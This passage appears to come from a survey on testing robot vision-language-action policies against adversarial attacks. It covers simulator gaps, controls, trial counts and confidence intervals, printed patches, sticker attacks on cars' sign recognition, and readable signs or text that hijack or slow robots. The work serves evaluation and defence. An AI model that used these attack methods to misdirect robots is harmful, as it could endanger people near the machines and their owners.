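Wu, Guo and colleagues found that restarting a run from one of LIBERO's standard snapshots may not repeat it exactly, because the snapshots omit part of the gripper's controller state, the latest observation and some details of the scene. Some pixels could differ from the original run by up to 198 brightness levels, about 25 times an attack budget of 8/255. A tester could mistake this difference for the effect of an attack. The repeated runs matched exactly once the researchers saved the missing information.

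Simulators also leave out much of what happens between printing a patch and the arm moving. The simulated camera usually has no automatic exposure, motion blur or compression. A patch pasted into the image keeps its exact colours, while the colours of a printed patch depend on the printer and the lighting. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by placing the patch in the simulated scene itself, so that it had the right perspective and other objects could cover it.

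Contact is hard to simulate because it depends on friction, mass and how materials bend. Simulators also usually omit delay, because they pause while the policy or the attacker computes. Such inaccuracies can help the attacker, as perfect colours do, or the policy, as objects that never slip do.

### Simulated and real success rates

Several studies since 2025 have run the same policies in simulation and on physical robots. Mostly, the policies that did better in simulation also did better in reality. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 across four policies, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. *DREAM* (2026) reports 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), simulated success also rose and fell at about the same points in training as real success.

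The success rates themselves are less reliable. In *SimFoundry* (2026), π0 stacked dishes in 100% of real trials but only 34% of simulated ones. In *GSWorld* (2025), π0 averaged 55% in reality and 43.5% in simulation. *DREAM*'s simulated rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), however, every policy did 9 to 31 points better in simulation, partly because a plastic bin was much lighter in reality and easier to push away. *SO-101 Bench* recommends reading simulated success as an upper bound on real success, but the other results show that this isn't a general rule.

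A high correlation can also come from very little data. *DREAM* compared three policies per task. Three unrelated points would show a correlation at least as strong as 0.98, positive or negative, about one time in eight. The correlation also depends on the choice of tasks. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 on general tasks, but 0.74 after adding three tasks that require precision. Individual trials match less well between simulation and reality than averages do. In *SO-101 Bench*, paired real and simulated trials had the same outcome 56–91% of the time, depending on the policy.

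All these figures come from trials without an attacker. A simulator that ranks policies correctly under normal conditions may rank them wrongly under attack, because an optimized perturbation can exploit details of the simulated images that a real camera doesn't reproduce. Simulation can also understate an attack's effect, as it did when the sensor attacks by Lu and colleagues harmed π0 far more on the physical arm than in simulation. To find out whether simulated robustness carries over to physical robots, researchers would have to run the same attacks on several policies in both settings and compare the drops in success.

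### Natural variation as a comparison

If a policy fails whenever somebody bumps its camera, its failure under a patch may have little to do with the attacker's skill, so attack results need a comparison with ordinary disturbances. When Liu, Lin and colleagues put a 25 cm patch of random colours under the object, the success rate of the policy FastWAM on LIBERO-Long fell from 93% to 42%. One of their optimized patches reduced it to 9%, so random colours alone accounted for 51 of the 84 points lost. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026), by contrast, random noise had little effect, but optimized perturbations cut success by 63–67% on average, depending on the policy.

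*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of seven kinds of ordinary variation on ten policies in simulation. The table gives success rates for four of the policies and five of the variations.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera view | Starting pose | Lighting | Background | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% |
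| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% |

Fei and colleagues write in their summary that success drops from 95% to below 30% under what they call modest changes of camera view or starting pose. That describes the results for π0 better than those for OpenVLA-OFT, and some of the changes were large. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. They also shifted the starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, which is about 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is radians.

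A second camera helps a model cope with a changed view. After such a change, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera completed 59.7% of tasks, while a version without it completed only 16.8%. Training on varied scenes also helps, but more with some changes than others. Retraining a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings raised its success under changed camera views from 55.6% to 92.8%, but under changed starting poses only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

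A policy can also appear robust to a variation because it ignores the input that changed. OpenVLA-OFT performed well with reworded instructions, but on LIBERO-Object it performed about as well with no instruction. When the instruction named a different object, the policy usually still reached for the original one.

### Searching the same range for the worst case

*LIBERO-Plus* measures average performance over a sample of variations. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares randomly chosen variations with the most damaging ones found in the same range.

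The variations can turn an object to any angle, move and adjust a light, or place an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, somewhere on the table. The search for harmful variations needs no access to the policy's internals. In each of 50 rounds, it tests ten variations, identifies which ones change the actions most or make the task fail, and samples the next ten near the most harmful ones.

| Policy and tasks | Variation | No change | Random choice | Worst found |
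|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | Object turned | 46.3% | 77% | 98% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | Light | 46.3% | 60% | 89% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | Picture on table | 46.3% | 52% | 90% |
| π0.5, four suites | Object turned | 4% | 35% | 86% |
| π0.5, four suites | Light | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| π0.5, four suites | Picture on table | 4% | 12% | 46% |

OpenVLA's failure rate on the long tasks averages just over 90% in the worst cases, but it already fails almost half of those tasks without any change. The results for π0.5 are more informative. A tester who placed pictures at random would conclude that they rarely matter, but in the worst positions they made the policy fail almost half the time.

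The worst cases also cluster in a small region. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 failed 98% of the time when the object's angle came from the worst region the search had found. When the researchers spread the angles ten times as widely, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random angles. Random tests can easily miss such a region. If it makes up 1% of the full range, there is a 61% chance that 50 random trials all miss it. This is a serious gap in a security claim, because a visitor with a barcode can choose where to put it.

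Liu, Ruan and colleagues allowed objects to be turned to any orientation, including cups knocked over, so some of the worst cases may be tasks that an arm can't finish. But the results of retraining suggest that many of the failures were avoidable. After π0.5 was trained on the worst cases, its failure rate with turned objects fell from 85.8% to 56.8%, while its failure rate without any change rose only from 4% to 5%.

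## Testing on physical robots

Papers on robot attacks use "physical" for three kinds of test. Some researchers design a patch using pictures of real robots, then run the attacked policy in a simulator. Others run a real robot and alter its inputs in software. Still others put a printed patch or another object in front of a real camera.

| Design | What is real | What is missing | Question it can answer |
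|---|---|---|---|
| Patch made from real pictures | The pictures behind the patch | Printer, lighting, camera, robot | Does the pattern still work on unfamiliar images? |
| Change injected into the inputs | Camera, robot, objects, timing | Printer and lighting; the attacker's way into the software | Can the robot recover from false inputs? |
| Object placed in the scene | The whole chain from object to movement | Usually the attacker's way into the room | Can a person in the room make the robot fail? |

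### Real pictures, simulated robots

Wang and colleagues call their patches "physical" when they designed them with recordings of real robots, although they tested them in LIBERO's simulator. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the label the same way in *When Robots Obey the Patch*. They designed patches on OpenVLA and tested them on OpenVLA-OFT, which they had not used in the design. One version of OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.25% of tasks without a patch, 5.75% with a patch made from simulated images, and 40.25% with a patch made from real images.

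The difference between 5.75% and 40.25% reflects how much effectiveness a patch loses when it is designed on one kind of image and used on another. It doesn't measure how much harder attacks are in the real world, because both patches were tested with the same simulated camera and arm. The transfer also ran from real pictures to simulation, whereas an attacker with a simulator would design a patch in simulation and use it on a real robot. The loss did not appear on π0, where success fell from 92.0% to 86.0% with the simulated-picture patch and to 83.5% with the real-picture patch. With 400 trials each, the gap between the two patches could be chance.

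Lu, Yu and colleagues give several reasons why physical transfer should be harder. Real scenes have more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion. A real robot also smooths its path, and its mechanical redundancy can partly make up for a bad decision. These reasons are plausible, but the ones about the robot can't explain a gap that arose entirely in a simulator.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also reports "physical" results of this kind, for patches that look like ordinary pictures. When the attacker could observe only OpenVLA's actions, patches made from real pictures caused 79.3% of simulated tasks to fail, while those made from simulated pictures caused 86.0% to fail.

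### Changing a real robot's inputs in software

Wu, Huang and colleagues tested a small two-camera arm, an AgileX Piper, running a version of FastWAM trained for it. They overlaid a patch on the head camera's feed and left the wrist camera's feed unchanged. With their strongest patch, the arm failed all ten trials on each of three tasks: putting a pen in a cup, putting a carrot in a bowl and stacking bowls. They rightly dropped a fourth task, which involved a drawer, because the arm failed all ten trials without any attack, so an attack couldn't have lowered its success rate.

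The real arm did not recover in the test, even with one clean camera. The test doesn't show that a printed copy would work, because the researchers did not randomly vary the angle or brightness when designing the patch, and the overlay kept its exact colours and position in every frame.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on a small robot car on an indoor track. A network compresses each camera image into 128 numbers, which the controller receives together with the car's speed and turning rate. The attacks could change each of these 130 numbers by up to 0.1 before they reached the controller.

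In the main comparison, the attacker had no access to the controller's internals and computed the changes on substitute models learned from recorded drives. The two baseline attacks were designed to make the substitute's actions differ as much as possible from normal. Fan and colleagues' method was instead designed to reach states avoided in the recordings of safe driving.

| Change to the inputs | Runs that left the track | Calculated 95% interval |
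|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | At most 14% |
| Random, same limit | 0 of 5 | At most 45% |
| Comparison attack on the chosen action | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Comparison attack on the action probabilities | 6 of 15 | 20–64% |
| Fan and colleagues' method | 17 of 19 | 69–97% |

Their method clearly did more than random changes. The evidence that the comparison attacks did too is weaker, because there were only five random runs. If the attack on the chosen action were no more effective than random noise, there would still be about a 15% chance that all four exits would fall among its ten runs and none among the five random ones. For the other comparison attack, the corresponding chance is 13%. Another 15 random runs would have largely settled the question.

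The low counts for the comparison attacks are also weak evidence of the controller's robustness. The substitute model had limited the attack on the chosen action. When Fan and colleagues used the controller's own gradients instead, that attack drove the car off the track in all five runs.

They describe the threat as a compromised perception system and did not try to fool the camera. A shift of 0.1 in each of the 130 numbers may not match any picture a camera could take, so the result applies to an attacker who has already broken into the car's software.

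### Objects in front of a real camera

Wang and colleagues also ran 100 trials on a physical UR10e arm filmed by a fixed webcam. The main text mentions three tasks, but the supplement lists four, including putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. The patch made about 43% of attempts fail, compared with up to 100% in simulation. If all 100 trials used the patch, the 95% confidence interval for the physical failure rate is about 34% to 53%.

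The test included only tasks that OpenVLA could do without the patch. This is sensible, but OpenVLA may still sometimes fail at those tasks without the patch. If it normally succeeds in 80% of attempts, then 20 percentage points of the 43% failure rate would be ordinary failures, and the patch would have spoiled only about 29% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Measuring the success rate without the patch in the same sessions would show how many of the failures were due to the patch.

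*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* describes the largest test with clearly reported trial counts. The researchers printed an 18 cm square patch and mounted it on a rigid stand, roughly facing an overhead camera. They ran 50 trials per condition, with OpenVLA controlling the arm.

| Task | Patch | Successes | Calculated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
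| Bottle into pot | No | 36 of 50 (72%) | 58–83% |
| Bottle into pot | Yes | 6 of 50 (12%) | 6–24% |
| Toy tiger to another bowl | No | 29 of 50 (58%) | 44–71% |
| Toy tiger to another bowl | Yes | 4 of 50 (8%) | 3–19% |

The success rate fell by 60 percentage points on the first task (95% interval about 42 to 72) and by 50 points on the second (about 32 to 64). The presence of the board therefore almost certainly lowered the success rate.

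The paper's threat model is harder to match with this setup. Its attacker designs the patch after seeing only the opening frames of a run. In simulation, the design took about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, whereas OpenVLA processes 30 frames in about five seconds. Printing the patch adds to the delay, so an attacker would presumably have to watch one run and use the patch in a later one.

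Lu, Yu and colleagues tested three tasks on a real arm, apparently three times each, and the robot failed every time. Nine failures in nine trials are consistent with a true failure rate as low as 72%. If there were only three trials in total, it could be as low as 37%. They also conclude from three trials that the patch works wherever it is placed, but a much larger simulated test suggests that placement matters. Liu, Lin and colleagues put the same patch in different places and ran 400 trials for each. FastWAM completed 35% of tasks when the patch lay under the object it had to pick up, but 76% to 85% when the patch lay at one of three fixed spots on the table.

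Two of the newer papers also tested printed patches on real robots. Liu, Lin and colleagues report that both of their printed patches disrupted an arm's tasks. Han and colleagues placed a patch in view of a Franka arm's single fixed camera and report that it repeatedly steered the arm towards the action they had chosen. A targeted result like this is easier to interpret than a plain failure, because any unfamiliar object might make a robot miss a cup, but few would make it perform one particular movement.

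Physical attacks are not always weaker than simulated ones, as the sensor attacks on π0 showed. Wang and colleagues' patch was weaker on physical robots, but with the 18 cm patch, 88% and 92% of physical trials failed, compared with an average of 81% across the simulated suites. These comparisons are rough because the physical and simulated tasks differed, and the policy in the 18 cm test already failed 28% to 42% of the time without the patch.

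### A harmless patch of the same size

The trials with the 18 cm board compared it with no board, so they can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of the board. Testers need a harmless counterpart for any object they add. In this case, it would be a harmless patch of the same size, on the same stand and in the same place.

Liu, Lin and colleagues ran this control in simulation, using the random-colour patch that cut FastWAM's success on LIBERO-Long by more than half. The table shows average success over the four LIBERO suites for the RMS version of their patch and for TAPDreamer, an earlier attack. They used FastWAM to design both patches.

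| Policy | No patch | Random colours | TAPDreamer | Liu, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 41.5% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 88.5% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 84.8% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 74.5% | 24.3% |

TAPDreamer appears to lower π0's performance by 18.5 percentage points, but a control patch of random colours lowers it by 16.75. Without that control, a tester would attribute to the attack a drop that almost any square of coloured paper could cause. The drop from random colours also varies by policy, from about 7 points on LaWAM to 33 on FastWAM, so a tester can't use one policy's control result to correct another's.

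The correction for the 18 cm patch is probably modest. In simulation, Wang and colleagues' random-noise patch reduced OpenVLA's performance by only about five points on average, but that patch hid nothing, and a board on a stand might.

The term "harmless" also needs a definition. Han and colleagues tested a natural-looking picture, which they call the clean patch, before optimizing it. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 39.5% of the time with this picture and 23.5% of the time with no patch. The picture may not account for all of this difference. Han and colleagues probably reused Wang and colleagues' failure rates without a patch, since the two sets match to the decimal, so the two conditions may have run on different installations.

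A good control for a printed patch is the same patch cut into small squares and shuffled. This keeps the colours, ink and paper glare but destroys the pattern. A blank board is also worth testing, since it shows how much of the effect comes from the board itself.

### Running the trials in mixed order

During a day of testing, a robot's motors warm up, its gripper pads wear, its battery runs down and the light shifts. Suppose these changes lower its success rate from 80% in the morning to 60% in the evening. If the tester runs all the clean trials before the attacked ones, an attack with no effect could appear to lower the success rate by up to 20 percentage points.

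From each starting position, the tester runs one trial with no patch, one with the harmless patch and one with the adversarial patch, in random order. The random order means drift affects all three conditions about equally, and using the same starting positions prevents an easy layout from favouring one condition.

Fan and colleagues collected their runs in four sessions over two days, without interleaving them, and ended each session with a run without an attack. They therefore treat comparisons within a session as the controlled evidence. In all four such comparisons between their method and one of the baseline attacks, the car scored worse under their method.

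### Deciding what counts as a failure

The tester should write down the success criteria, including the time limit, before the first attacked trial. In the simulations for the 18 cm patch, the attack also slowed runs in which the robot eventually succeeded. Giving partial credit for delay raised the attack's average score from 81.0% to 89.3%. With a slightly shorter time limit, some of those slow runs would have counted as failures.

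Fan and colleagues' safety score shows how much such choices matter. It is the percentage of steps in which the car goes too fast or turns too sharply, and if the car leaves the track, all the remaining steps count as violations. Under their method, the car typically left the track after 93 of 300 steps, so the remaining 207 steps alone contribute 69% to the score of such a run. The average score of 65.2% therefore mostly reflects how soon the car left the track, and is little evidence of reckless driving beforehand.

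The limit for sharp turns came from the clean runs themselves, at the value the car exceeded in 5% of steps. This is partly why the score without an attack was 9.0% instead of zero. This method is reasonable if the tester sets the limit using separate runs before the comparison starts.

In one of Fan and colleagues' simulated drone tasks, stronger attacks raised the average reward from 829 to 964, while the safety cost rose from about 9 to 256. A tester who recorded only the reward would have concluded that the attacks helped.

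Whoever applies the criteria may judge a half-closed drawer more harshly if they know that the patch is active. A second person can instead score the video, with a grey square covering the patch and an identical square in the clean runs. Blinding is easier with software injection, because the room looks the same in every trial. The program can choose the condition at random and reveal it only after the operator has recorded the result. Fan and colleagues' operator labelled by hand each time the car left the track. Blinding would matter less there than for a task such as placing a bottle neatly in a pot, because a car leaving a track is hard to misjudge.

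### Emergency stops

A tester who tries to make a robot misbehave needs an emergency stop within reach, and preferably speed and force limits that don't depend on the policy. People should stay outside the arm's range during trials that involve an attack.

A stop also affects the data because it ends a trial before its outcome is known. Suppose 50 attacked trials produce 14 successes, 30 failures and six stops. The failure rate is between 60%, if the robot would have recovered in all six stopped trials, and 72%, if it would have failed in all six. The report should list stops separately and give both figures.

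An operator who expects trouble will press the stop button sooner. A written rule helps prevent this, for example to stop when the robot's hand leaves a marked area or presses on the table with more than a set force. If possible, the controller should apply the rule automatically in every condition. Stops under the harmless patch then show how often the rule triggers without an attack.

### What 10, 20 or 50 trials can establish

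The intervals in the tables above, apart from those for zero events, use Wilson's formula. For a measured rate *p̂* in *n* trials, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For six successes in 50 trials, the 95% Wilson interval is 5.6% to 23.8%. The simpler textbook formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives 3% to 21%. It fails when there are no successes, because it gives an interval of zero width.

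Wu, Huang and colleagues used Wilson intervals for their robot arm's success rate. For zero successes in ten trials, the interval reaches 28%, so their results don't establish that the patch always makes the arm fail. The results also can't rank the strongest attacks. On the bowl-stacking task, the arm also failed every trial under two of the six earlier attacks they tried. With ten trials per attack, an attack that left no successes would differ at the usual 5% significance level only from one that left at least five.

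When the count is zero, the tester usually wants only an upper limit. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot completes 20 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 13.9%. A robot that fails one time in eight would complete 20 trials without a failure about 7% of the time.

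Choosing the worst patch after the fact can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose a tester tries ten patches, with ten trials each, and every patch has a true failure rate of 50%. There is a 43% chance that at least one patch will show eight or more failures by chance, and reporting a failure rate of 80% or higher for that patch would be wrong. To avoid this error, the tester can use the first round to choose a patch and then run fresh trials to measure it.

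### Claiming a failure rate below 1%

The same formula gives the number of trials needed to support a claim of robustness at 95% confidence.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

At three minutes per trial, including the time to put the objects back, 299 trials take about 15 hours. A robot also needs a true failure rate far below the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5% would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time.

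These numbers assume independent trials. Repeated trials from the same starting position tend to succeed or fail together, which reduces the information in each one. If each group has *m* trials whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then *n* trials are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 300 trials from ten starting positions and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is 77. With no failures, the upper limit is then about 3.8% instead of 1%. Thirty starting positions with ten trials each would be worth 158 independent trials for the same amount of work.

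The 299 trials also cover only one printed pattern, so a second pattern needs 299 of its own.

For the policies in these studies, a claim of less than 1% failure is out of reach anyway, since the OpenVLA arm failed 28% to 42% of trials with nothing in front of the camera. A more realistic claim is that a patch adds no more than a certain number of percentage points to the failure rate. If the ordinary success rate is *p* and the largest acceptable loss is Δ, the number of trials per condition is roughly

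$$n \approx \frac{(1.64 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

If a robot succeeds in 72% of trials and the patch in fact does nothing, about 250 trials with the patch and 250 without it give an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the patch lowers the success rate by less than ten percentage points. Ruling out a loss of five points takes about 1,000 trials of each kind, or 100 hours of robot time at three minutes per trial.

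## What small digital perturbations say about deployment risk

Changing pixels across the whole camera image by a few brightness levels can make OpenVLA fail every task in simulation, but a visitor can't make that change with a sticker or a lamp. Whether a robot's owner should worry depends on who could make the change, what else that person could do, and whether a policy that resists this change also resists more practical attacks.

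### Reasons to take the test seriously

Some attackers can control part of what a robot sees but can't send it commands. With the robot that Nagaraja and colleagues modelled, an attacker could do this by taking over the external camera, which provides a wider view of the workspace and sends video to the planning computer over a separate connection.

Digital signatures don't necessarily protect the camera feed. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) examines SROS 2, the security layer of ROS 2, a software framework that many robots use to pass data between programs. SROS 2 authenticates data only after a program publishes it, so if malicious code changes a picture just before then, the altered picture still gets a valid signature. The paper proposes having a protected chip sign and number each picture when it is captured.

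The same paper treats forging live video from several cameras as impractical, because the false views would have to agree with one another. Its own attack forges a single photograph of the finished job. A faint perturbation avoids the problem of matching views because it starts from the true video, so the camera views still agree and the arm in the picture still responds to commands. Blurring or delaying the true video also has this advantage and takes less skill.

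Attackers may also succeed without access to the target's weights. *Laundering AI Authority* reports that subtle image changes computed on public versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, reliably misled commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. Those attackers supplied the image file directly, and the targets were not robots. A robot that looks up product photographs from outside suppliers would give an attacker a similar way to supply altered images, without access to its cameras.

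### What else the same attacker could do

The main objection to treating small digital perturbations as a deployment risk is that attackers rarely have access to the camera feed, and those who do usually have simpler options. An attacker who can alter the images sent over a robot's wireless link may also be able to alter its motor commands. Even an attacker who can alter only the images can black them out as the gripper closes.

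A camera may also fail to capture a faint pattern. Suppose a digital attack makes neighbouring columns of pixels alternately 8 levels brighter and 8 levels darker. If a printed copy appears half a pixel to one side in the camera's view, each camera pixel covers half of a brighter stripe and half of a darker one, so the changes cancel out. Cameras capture broader patterns better, but an attacker has fewer of them to choose from.

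These objections concern the attack itself. Even if they are valid, the test may still reveal a general weakness. Carlini and colleagues suggested that it does, arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

### Does resistance carry over?

Results for π0.5 support that argument for patches but not for ordinary lighting. Changes of two brightness levels reduced its success rate by between a third and nine-tenths on Pan and colleagues' three tasks, and a patch designed for it made it fail nearly every task it could otherwise do. Yet when Liu, Ruan and colleagues varied the lighting at random, it failed 5% of the time, compared with 4% under normal lighting, so its sensitivity to small perturbations did not predict how well it would handle a change in lighting.

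Resistance to small changes doesn't guarantee resistance to large ones, as Gilmer and colleagues showed by changing the background behind Mądry and colleagues' digits. Lu and colleagues made VLAs more resistant to sensor attacks by retraining them on simulated versions of those attacks, so their result doesn't show whether training on small-norm perturbations would have helped.

OpenVLA-OFT offers some evidence in the other direction. It did better than OpenVLA both under the five natural variations compared earlier and under attack at 4/255. But different researchers ran the two attacks, and two policies can't establish a correlation. A direct test would rank a dozen policies separately by the perturbation budget that halves their success rate, their failure rate under a patch, and their failure rate under natural variation. Even with twelve policies, a rank correlation below about 0.6 could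 easily be due to chance.

Passing a small-perturbation test may be more informative than failing it. At 8/255, all four policies with published results lost nearly half of their success or more. If almost every policy fails, a failure says little about which ones a sticker would also stop. Let *V* mean that a policy is vulnerable to a printed patch and *F* that it fails the digital test. Bayes' rule gives

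$$\frac{P(V \mid F)}{P(\text{not } V \mid F)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(\text{not } V)} \times \frac{P(F \mid V)}{P(F \mid \text{not } V)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a tester thinks a policy is 60% likely to be vulnerable to an adversarial patch, and that 98% of vulnerable policies and 90% of the others fail the digital test. A failure would raise the tester's estimate only to 62%, while a pass would lower it to 23%. A pass is this informative only if the attack was strong enough to break most policies.

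### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Research on traffic signs shows that a published attack can perform very differently on a commercial product. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks, which use printed stickers to hide a sign from a car's camera, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. These are not small-norm attacks, but for both kinds, results on a research model may not hold on a deployed machine.

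The researchers could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two public object detectors and hoped the cars would make the same mistakes. Two cars recognized stop signs and three recognized 25 mph signs, with one car recognizing both, which made five pairings of car and sign. Testing each pairing with three attacks and two detectors gave 30 combinations. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the sunny top deck of a car park.

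Every car displayed the unaltered signs in all its runs. The attack never stopped the car from displaying the sign in 28 of the 30 combinations, and it succeeded all three times in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
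|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Success on research models was a poor guide to which attack would work on these cars. The attack with the best published record never worked, while the one with the worst record worked every time in one combination.

The 6.7% is an average over combinations, so it doesn't measure the risk to a particular car. Both successes were against the same car model's stop-sign detection, where two of the six stickers tried worked every time. An attacker who rents that car model can try all six and keep one that works. The other cars may also be less safe than they look, because at one-sided 95% confidence, three failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. Three successes are compatible with a rate as low as 37% at the same confidence level.

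The team scored whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, not whether anyone drove through a junction. It also tested only slow driving in bright light.

### How cars remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues found a possible reason for the low success rate. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, even when it had been hidden for a minute. Ordinary object tracking drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

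This memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To fake one, a single success is enough. If there are *n* such moments and the outcomes are independent, then

$$P(\text{hidden}) = p^n \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{faked}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

where *p* is the chance of hiding the sign at one moment and *q* is the chance of faking it at one moment.

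| Detection moments | Hiding, 90% each time | Faking, 10% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

If a system remembers each sign it detects, an attack that hides a sign must succeed at every moment, while an attack that makes a fake sign appear needs to succeed only once. Over ten independent moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment is therefore less likely to succeed overall than an appearing attack that works 10% of the time. When the researchers rescored earlier attacks to account for this memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

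In practice, the moments are correlated, since a sticker that fools the detector at 20 metres will probably also fool it at 19. This correlation moves both overall success rates back towards the single-moment rates. If all ten moments always had the same outcome, hiding would succeed 90% of the time and faking 10%.

Memory of stop signs can't explain all the results on the cars, because the car without it resisted all six stickers and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. The researchers say only that memory might be a major factor. Differences between the cars' detection models and the public ones could matter as much.

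OpenVLA has no memory of earlier frames, but its testers still have to ask whether an attack must succeed once or throughout a run. One bad movement is enough to knock over a glass, whereas keeping the arm away from a cup for a whole task takes sustained interference. It would be hard to hide a person for long from a safety system that keeps a record of where it last detected them, but a single false detection of a person could stop the robot.

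### Signs that people can read

An attacker who can put a sign in front of a robot may not need an optimized pattern, because vision-language models read text in the scene and sometimes treat it as an instruction. *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (UC Santa Cruz, 2026) describes CHAI, an attack that uses readable signs. Its success rates were 95.5% for a drone following an object, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for drone landing. The signs also worked on a small robot car, in both good and bad lighting. The researchers plan to compare such signs with conventional attacks that use visual noise.

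An attack can work with ordinary words that haven't been optimized. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested stickers printed with such words in a simulated home, where a robot used CLIP to recognize objects. The attack succeeded 67.8% of the time. The objects were clearly visible, but the printed words overrode their appearance.

Some simple defences work well against misleading text in the picture. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 misleading messages on robots that sort objects, using three scene arrangements and three wordings of the operator's command. Warning the model in its prompt was 75–100% effective, depending on the model, and checking its decision in a second stage was 85–100% effective. Masking all text in the picture was 100% effective, but a robot that has to read labels can't use that defence.

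A sign can also slow a robot down. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* describes a July 2026 study from Michigan Technological University, in which text in the scene made models reason at length before answering. The largest slowdown was nearly sevenfold, on a model closely related to the one the researchers had used to develop the text. Two models they had not used for development slowed by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5.

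The researchers then printed a sign on A3 paper and showed it to a camera on a small robot. One model took almost five times as long to respond, and the others took about twice as long. The robot never moved, so the test doesn't show whether the delay would be dangerous. Random paragraphs had almost no effect, so the presence of text alone did not cause the delay. An owner can limit the delay by capping the length of the model's reasoning and setting a timeout, after which the robot switches to a simple fallback.

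A simple pattern of black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is, according to University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The stripes cause errors in systems that estimate depth from two cameras, because the repeated pattern makes it hard to match each stripe in one image to the same stripe in the other.

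Change in pixel brightness is not a natural measure of the size of any of these attacks. A black letter on white paper changes pixels by close to the full range, so a test that limits pixel changes to 8/255 excludes every sign in these studies.

### Instructions, hostile and plain

An attacker who can give the robot instructions can also attack it through text. Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, took methods for defeating chatbots' safety training and adapted them to VLAs. With access to the model's weights, they found text that could steer common VLAs to almost any action. They inserted the text once, at the start of a task, and its effect often lasted for many steps. The text doesn't have to mention harm, because meaningless characters can produce a harmful movement.

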